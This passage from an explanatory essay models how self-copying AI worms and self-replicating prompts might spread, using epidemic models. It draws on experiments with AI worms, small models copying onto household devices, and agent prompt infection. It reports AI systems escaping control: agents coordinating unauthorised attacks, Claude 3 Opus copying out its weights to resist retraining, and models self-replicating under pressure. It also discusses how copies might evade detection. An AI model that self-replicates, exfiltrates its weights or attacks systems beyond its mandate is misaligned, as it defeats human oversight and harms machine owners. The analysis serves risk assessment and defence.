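| Worm installed a working copy | 20.4 | 2.7 |

(Guan and colleagues state that the worm gained control of 73.8 per cent of the network. That is the share of machines whose weakness it had identified. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70 per cent.)

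The worm had found the weakness in most of the machines it failed to infect, but couldn't exploit it. Across all runs, it made 954 attempts and identified the right weakness in 785. It gained control in 346 of those, or 44 per cent, and most of the failures came from faulty code written by the model. About a third of all attempts produced a working copy.

A failed attempt did not make a machine immune. Other copies tried again, often with a different approach, and some succeeded. The machines that the worm missed were therefore still susceptible when the experiment ended, except for any that may have been too difficult for this model however often it tried. The 62 per cent is the share infected after a week, not a final size, and the worm would probably have infected more machines with more time. Seven days are too few to tell which of the remaining machines it could have infected.

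Growth also slowed more than the SI model predicts. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network and had infected 20 of the 33 machines by the seventh day. A logistic curve that started from one infected machine and reached half of the network at the same time would have reached about 26 by then. Some of the difference comes from averaging, since chance delays some runs, which flattens the average curve. But Guan and colleagues also describe the early growth as linear, whereas a logistic curve starts out exponential.

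Differences between the machines can explain the later slowdown. The worm infected the easier machines first and was left with the harder ones, as in the community of two groups with unequal susceptibility. The early growth may have been linear because all copies in the main experiment sent their questions to a fixed pool of graphics chips, so twice as many copies may not have been able to make twice as many attacks. Guan and colleagues warn that the shared pool could also have made the worm spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single chip.

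The pool also affects what the 62 per cent measures. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a graphics chip that could run the model. The others ran the worm's much smaller control program and relied on a model elsewhere for reasoning. The main runs did not install the model even on those five. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. In an outbreak of this kind, infected hosts without a suitable chip could keep infecting others only while they could reach a machine that had one.

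Guan and colleagues argue that patching would protect machines less against an AI worm than against an ordinary one. A patch that closes one weakness makes a machine immune to a worm that uses only that weakness, but an AI worm can look for another. It can also use weaknesses that became public after its training. In tests on three machines with such weaknesses, the AI worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts after the researchers gave it the published information.

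In terms of epidemic models, a machine counts as removed only if its owner has closed every weakness the AI can find, and new discoveries can make it susceptible again. Guan and colleagues say the surviving copies could also reinfect cleaned machines. This is plausible, but they did not test it because nobody cleaned any machines during the experiment.

The experiment's network was easier to infect than a real company's, because companies have many machines without a known weakness, use security software and often divide their networks into parts that can't reach one another. The share infected in the experiment therefore can't be applied to a real company. The speed may be more informative. The worm needed days where Slammer needed minutes because each target took hundreds of queries to the model. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and better models to shorten this time.

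### Household devices

The number of vulnerable machines would be far larger if a self-copying AI could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this for the AI company Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* and concluded that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expected a doubling time of days but did not measure it in an outbreak.

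Researchers first tested whether a small model could get an AI running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. The AI it set up was a different model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

The researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and individually had too little memory to hold the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, according to 华尔街见闻. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes. An AI that needs hundreds of queries for each target would take days to infect one, which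 fits the expected doubling time.

A working copy of this model needs 15 boxes, so it takes 15 infected boxes to make one infectious host. In the test, all 15 were on the same local network. Few homes have that many boxes, so outside the laboratory a copy would probably have to connect boxes in different homes over the Internet, which is slower.

The supply of such devices is large. According to 华尔街见闻, the Kimwolf network of hijacked devices included more than two million at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman calculated that two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the split model at once, with the combined computing power of about 40 data-centre chips. If all two million were vulnerable to an AI that doubled every three days, logistic growth from a single device would reach half of them in about nine weeks.

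No model small enough for these devices has completed the whole sequence. In the full test, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, it installed the 8-billion-parameter model rather than a copy of itself. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, so the small copies probably could not have kept spreading without the larger model.

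Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also found that copies can learn from notes left by earlier ones. Nolan reports that, with these notes, small models' success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The epidemic models in the earlier sections treat β as constant, but if later generations transmit better than the first, an outbreak would speed up as it spreads, and an estimate from its first days would be too low.

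### What critics doubt

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", Kurtzer wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the successful tests left out some security steps.

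Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show a small model spreading by itself, and Zhou and Freeman don't claim that it did. Their title says only that models "may be capable" of it. The use of open machines is a more serious limitation for an epidemic model, because the trial left out the time and failures involved in breaking in. It therefore can't be used to estimate β for protected devices. The experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues did include breaking in, but only to machines with planted weaknesses.

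His point about the instructions concerns how an outbreak would begin and has little bearing on how far it would spread, because a person could deliberately give a model the same instructions.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Mirai spread across badly secured household devices in 2016 without any AI, and it spread much faster than Zhou and Freeman expect of a small model. Unlike Mirai, an AI would be able to deal with devices its makers had not prepared for, which could increase the number of vulnerable machines.

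Another reason for doubt is that the largest open models need expensive hardware that is already in demand, and its owners would notice if something else were using it. This objection is strongest for models that need several data-centre chips. It is weaker for models small enough to run on television boxes, whose owners may never notice, but so far those models all fail the full test.

### Prompts that copy themselves

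Self-copying prompts can also spread between AI agents. An agent that reads one follows its instructions and passes it on to other agents. Only the text is copied, not the model weights, so file size and hardware don't limit the spread. Because the agents already exist, this isn't self-copying AI in the sense used here, but researchers have applied epidemic models to it directly.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated groups of 30 to 50 agents that talked to one another after one of them had received a self-copying prompt. The prompt reached every agent, as the SI model predicts, before a quarter of the simulated turns had passed.

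*AgentWorm* (2026) adds recovery, using an SIS model in which cleaned agents can catch the prompt again. Infected agents never got rid of the prompt by themselves in its tests, so the model assumes that human operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents in each cycle of interaction. The infected share settles at about 95 per cent even for the most resistant AI model tested.

For this AI model, the paper puts R0 at 21 or more over a whole infection. In an SIS model, an R0 of 21 means that 1 − 1/21, or about 95 per cent, of the agents are infected. The paper also gives an R0 of 2, which would mean that only half were infected, but that figure counts the infections an agent causes in one cycle, and an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, R0 would fall to about 2.1 and the infected share to about 52 per cent. The result therefore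 depends heavily on the recovery rate, which the paper assumed rather than measured.

### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a self-copying AI spreading outside a laboratory. But AI agents have taken part in real attacks. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operations. People still stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign, and the agent was a closed model whose weights stayed on its developer's servers.

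Whether an AI can copy itself and whether it would do so without instructions are separate questions. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a suitable computer system and their task put them under pressure. Such tendencies affect how often outbreaks start, but not how many machines an outbreak reaches once it has taken off.

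The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that an outbreak would stay small. The first demonstrations of the whole sequence, from breaking into a machine to installing a working copy that infects another, date from May and June 2026, so people have had little time to try it elsewhere.

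## Does the survivors result carry over to self-copying AI?

The hopeful argument about self-copying AI runs as follows:

1. Outbreaks end with some hosts uninfected.
2. Self-copying AI would spread as outbreaks do.
3. Self-copying AI would therefore leave many machines uninfected.

Few people have made this argument in full. Boudry makes part of it when he writes that parasites rarely kill off their hosts and that antivirus makers catch up with new computer viruses, and Vermeer adds that societies survived past plagues. Both describe what has usually happened, whereas epidemic theory would give a reason to expect it again. If owners eventually clean and patch every infected machine, each copy makes only a limited number of further copies, so R0 is finite. According to the equations, at least a share e^(−R0) of machines then stays uninfected, however clever the AI is.

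*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that shutting down servers no longer works once an AI can copy itself reliably, because the copies can hide, resist removal and keep improving. It warns of a "point of no return" after which people could not regain control. In epidemic terms, the removal rate γ would fall towards zero while the transmission rate β rose, and the outbreak would follow the SI model.

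Whether many machines would escape a self-copying AI depends on which kind of outbreak it resembles. The general claim that outbreaks leave some hosts uninfected is not enough to answer this, because the Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

### Which model fits

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a copy run until someone removes it? | SI, for as long as nobody acts | SIR or SIS |
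| Does cleanup keep the same AI from getting back in? | SIR | SIS |
| Can the AI find another way into a patched machine? | SIS, after a delay | SIR |
| Can most machines run the AI? | Same model, many hosts | Same model, few hosts |
| Do defenders remove copies within about one doubling time? | No large outbreak | SIR or SIS with a high R0, which at first looks like SI |

Unlike a person with influenza, who usually recovers without help, an infected computer usually needs someone to clean it. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, a newly infected machine normally held the full model and needed nothing further from the machine that had infected it. The last copy in their chain was still working when they stopped the test. An unopposed outbreak would therefore follow the SI model, so the result that an unopposed epidemic spares some hosts doesn't carry over. Machines can escape only if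 people act or copies fail for other reasons.

Copies might fail fairly often. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists detection and shutdown, used-up computing budgets, and lost access to resources as causes of loss. Restarting a machine might also end a copy, as it did with Code Red and Mirai, unless the AI has arranged to start again. Some owners would have a financial reason to look for copies. Air and colleagues put the rent of the two chips that ran their largest model at $5 to $8 an hour, so one copy would take up hardware that rents for $120 to $190 a day. The owner of an infected television box would lose very little and so have less reason to look.

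Whether cleanup makes a machine immune depends on what the owner does. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour that spreads between sessions of AI agents, and counts a session as removed once someone quarantines or resets it. Quarantine prevents further contact, but a reset leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a session that returns to work could presumably pick up the same behaviour again.

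That model also allows rogue behaviour to arise by accident in a session that has had no contact with an infected one. The final-size relation does not include this, because it follows a single outbreak from a few initial cases. Self-copying AI could restart in a similar way, since anyone who kept the software could release it again, putting machines that escaped the first outbreak at risk.

*AgentWorm* concludes from its SIS model that infection with a self-copying prompt settles to a stable level, "not to total saturation". This holds only for the number of agents infected at any one time, since nearly all agents in such a model eventually catch the prompt.

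Patching protects a machine for longer than a reset does, but perhaps not permanently, because a worm like that of Guan and colleagues can use newly published weaknesses. Each one may make a patched machine susceptible again until its owner installs the next patch. This lies between the SIR and SIS models, like a disease with fading immunity.

The number of machines that can run the AI determines how many hosts there are, but not which model applies. Machines without suitable hardware escape because, like the machines patched against Slammer, they can't be infected. Rare hardware also lowers β for an AI that scans addresses at random, because fewer of its scans find a suitable machine. If suitable machines are ten times rarer, R0 is ten times lower. An AI that looked up likely targets would partly avoid this reduction.

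The search for targets, which Air and colleagues didn't test, could matter more than the speed of copying. If a copy took ten days to find each machine it could infect, and owners removed copies after ten days on average, R0 would be about 1 whether copying took an hour or a minute.

Without that delay, a copy that took 54 minutes per attempt and succeeded one time in three would infect another machine every 2.7 hours on average. To prevent an outbreak, defenders would have to remove the average copy in less time than that. If removal took ten days, the median time that companies need to detect an intrusion, R0 would be about 90. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that every copy immediately finds its next target.

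### An example with a three-day doubling time

An AI on household devices would probably spread more slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it doubles every three days without removal, the transmission rate is 0.693/3, or 0.231 per day, and R0 is 0.231 times the average number of days before cleanup. This calculation assumes even mixing, and nobody has measured the transmission rate or the time before cleanup in a real outbreak.

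| Average time before cleanup | R0 | Never infected, if cleanup immunises | Infected at any time, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.9 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 14% | 57% |
| 3 days | 0.7 | nearly all | none, because the spread dies out |

If cleanup took 30 days on average and left the cleaned devices immune, about 2,000 of two million vulnerable devices would escape infection. About 270,000 would escape if cleanup took ten days, and probably none if it took more than about 63 days. To prevent a large outbreak, cleanup has to take less than 4.3 days on average.

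The average infection time can be misleading if a few owners never check their devices. Suppose that nine in ten infected devices are cleaned and patched after an average of three days, but the remaining tenth stay infected for 100 days. The average is then 12.7 days and R0 is 2.9, so only 6 per cent of devices escape infection. The outbreak would have stopped if every owner had acted as quickly as most did.

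Temporary immunity gives a result between the two right-hand columns. If cleanup takes ten days and the AI needs another 90 days on average to find a new way into a cleaned machine, then in the long run about 6 per cent of machines are infected at any time and another 51 per cent are temporarily immune. Although few machines are infected at once, one that has never been infected would catch the AI after about 76 days on average.

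The three-day doubling time in the example assumes no removal, but people watching a real outbreak would see the growth that remains after removal. If they observed a doubling time of three days while owners were already cleaning machines after three days on average, R0 would be about 1.7, not 0.7. The outbreak would continue and leave 31 per cent of machines uninfected. Confusing the two doubling times could make defenders think they were already doing enough.

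Slow growth also gives defenders time to change the outcome. An AI that starts on one device and doubles every three days infects only about 1,000 devices in the first 30 days. If manufacturers and network operators then cut the average cleanup time to two days, R0 would fall to 0.46 and the AI would infect about 900 more devices before dying out. Almost all of the two million devices would escape because people intervened, not because the AI was running out of susceptible devices, and those that escaped would still be susceptible.

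Such a response is possible but hard to count on. After Mirai, Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers quickly. Owners of machines infected with Code Red were much slower, despite heavy news coverage. And a thousand infected television boxes among two million might not be noticed at all.

### When copies help one another

The calculations so far assume that each copy works alone. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens if AI agents get better at breaking into machines as their numbers grow. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board to share weaknesses they had found and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other companies' systems.

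In their model without collaboration, each active AI system tries to add others and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) systems on average, and the population loses a share μ of its members in the time one attempt takes. The population grows if

κq > μ

The ratio κq/μ works like R0. If it is below one, the population shrinks whether it starts with ten systems or ten thousand.

With collaboration, the whole population works on one attempt at a time, and its chance of success, p, rises with its size, N. Let p₀ be the chance measured in a test with N₀ systems. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

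p = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−g)

where g measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−g). If an attempt succeeds, every member can add κ systems, so the population grows once p exceeds μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical size:

N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/g)

In their example, a group of 16 systems succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts but needs to succeed in 20 per cent to grow. With g at 0.035, doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. A population of more than about 463 would still grow, even though tests of 16 had shown the population shrinking. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who studied how animals benefit from living in groups.

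A threshold like this would make small outbreaks safer than the SIR model suggests. In that model, a single case can start a large outbreak whenever R0 is above one. With a threshold, a few escaped copies would tend to die out, and defenders could end an outbreak by pushing the population below the threshold, without finding every copy. But a release of thousands of systems at once might start growing immediately. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of cybersecurity skills used at most 16.

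Their threshold is also very sensitive to g, which nobody has measured for this task. Doubling g in the example lowers the critical size from 463 to 86, and halving it raises it to about 13,400. Collaboration could therefore protect strongly against small releases or hardly at all.

The model can't be used to estimate how many machines would stay uninfected, because it counts active AI systems rather than machines. It also assumes that computing power and other resources never run short, so above the threshold the population of AI systems keeps growing.

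### Reasons to expect limited spread, and the replies

The recent history of worms supports the more hopeful view. Halstead and Righetti report that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, and that some infected tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and recent major attacks have come from states. The main obstacle is developing what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that needs no action by a user and gives the attacker extensive control. Many of their respondents estimated that this was at least ten times harder than the other work needed for a destructive worm.

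AI is weakening this obstacle. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong records. Both answers predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. An adaptive worm might not need an elite exploit, because it can use different weaknesses on different machines, including unchanged default passwords. Without an elite exploit, it would infect neglected machines but not well-secured ones.

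Defenders can look for signs such as large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and scanning of the network. Air and colleagues found that copies moved the model's files in several ways and set up each new machine differently, so one fixed detection rule would miss some of them. Visible traffic protects an office with a monitored network better than a home, where probably nobody is watching. Min (2026) notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that real networks often have security monitoring that the test machines lacked.

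AI can also help with patching. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm so that it finds weaknesses and repairs them. Defenders would have an advantage because they can repair many of their own machines at once, while an attacking worm has to break into each one. But patching can't protect devices whose makers no longer issue updates, and owners may hold back from installing a patch that causes problems of its own, as happened with the patch against Slammer.

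Who gets new AI models first could affect this race. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders unrestricted access four months before a model's public release. The median respondents expected this to lower the risk compared with immediate release. But several doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought the later release would cancel much of the benefit.

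People who are alarmed about self-copying AI often point out that it would have no central off switch. Air and colleagues warn that defenders would have to disable every copy, and Zhou and Freeman raise the same concern about household devices. WannaCry shows how much a single switch can matter, and an attacker would be unlikely to leave one in again. However, a worm without an off switch can still have a high removal rate. Owners eventually removed Slammer machine by machine, although Conficker lingered for years.

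Some of the tested systems had weak points that many copies shared. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), a summary of the debate, points out that the model directing the worm in Zhou and Freeman's trial ran on a separate server because the imitation Android devices were too small for it. Disconnecting that server would probably have stopped the spread. In Guan and colleagues' design, most infected machines depended on a few with graphics chips, although they could switch to another if one failed. Air and colleagues' self-contained copies had no such weak point, but each needed expensive hardware.

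An AI could avoid the hardware problem by using cheap devices, but it would be slower. Slower spread would not by itself leave more machines uninfected, because the number that escape depends on how many others each copy infects before removal. An AI that takes a week to infect each new device still has an R0 of about 50 if devices stay infected for a year. However, Zhou and Freeman's results may overstate β. According to The Dispute Index, they regard their success rate as an upper limit because the devices had an open connection that required no login.

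The arguments for limited spread are strongest for large models, which need scarce hardware in places where people are likely to notice them. They are weaker for small models on neglected devices, where cleanup could take months. Qwen3.6-27B has completed the whole self-copying process on servers with data-centre chips, but no small model has done so on cheap household devices. A small model that could do this would weaken the case for limited spread more than faster copying between data centres would.

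### From uninfected machines to safe people

Even if many machines escaped infection, people wouldn't necessarily be safe. The final-size relation counts infected hosts but doesn't measure the harm each infection causes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes possible effects ranging from a nuisance, like a bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and the same number of infected machines could produce either.

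The two destructive worms of 2017 show that the harm a worm does is only loosely connected to how far it spreads. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, although NotPetya's makers aimed it at a single country. WannaCry reached less than 0.1 per cent of the computers running older versions of Windows, but it still disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of either attack could have cost around $100 billion.

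An AI may not need to spread widely to do harm. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking methods than about AI getting out of control. A criminal could do serious damage by attacking a few well-chosen targets, even if the AI never copied itself and so had an R0 of zero.

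Conversely, an AI could infect every vulnerable machine and kill nobody. The Slammer worm infected nearly all the machines it could, and owners then removed it. Zhou and Freeman estimate that an AI that took over two million television boxes would gain about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips. That might be enough to cause a nuisance or attack websites, but it is tiny compared with what AI companies already use. The most drastic scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* concerns a model that "wanted to wreak havoc" and had the means to do it. An AI that can spread would not necessarily have either the desire or the means.

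The comparison with plague makes it easy to confuse uninfected hosts with surviving people, because people are both the hosts and the victims of a plague. If 20 per cent of people never catch a deadly infection, at least those people survive it. The hosts of self-copying AI are machines. A person whose computer escapes infection may still depend on an infected hospital or power company, and a person whose computer is infected may never notice. We therefore can't infer what share of people would survive from the fact that 20 per cent of machines escape infection.

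Unlike a virus, an AI agent may copy itself only as a means to another goal, which could also limit its spread in a way that epidemic models don't include. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to spread a changing workload across machines. Such an agent needs only as many copies as the work requires, so it might stop copying itself while most machines are still uninfected.

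Other aims could have the opposite effect. In a second test in the same work, an automated process kept shutting down services to free resources. An agent trying to keep its service running would have a reason to replace every copy it lost, and perhaps to make spares. Cleanup would then raise β as well as γ, and none of the standard models allows for that. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which a threat to an AI's values had a similar effect. After training on documents implying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group.

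A limit on copying would also have to hold in every copy. Copies might not have a count of the others. The worm built by Guan and colleagues could also change its own code after infecting a machine. If one copy lost the limit, its descendants would keep spreading after the others had stopped. With a doubling time of three days and no removal, that copy would become about a million in 60 days if enough susceptible machines remained.
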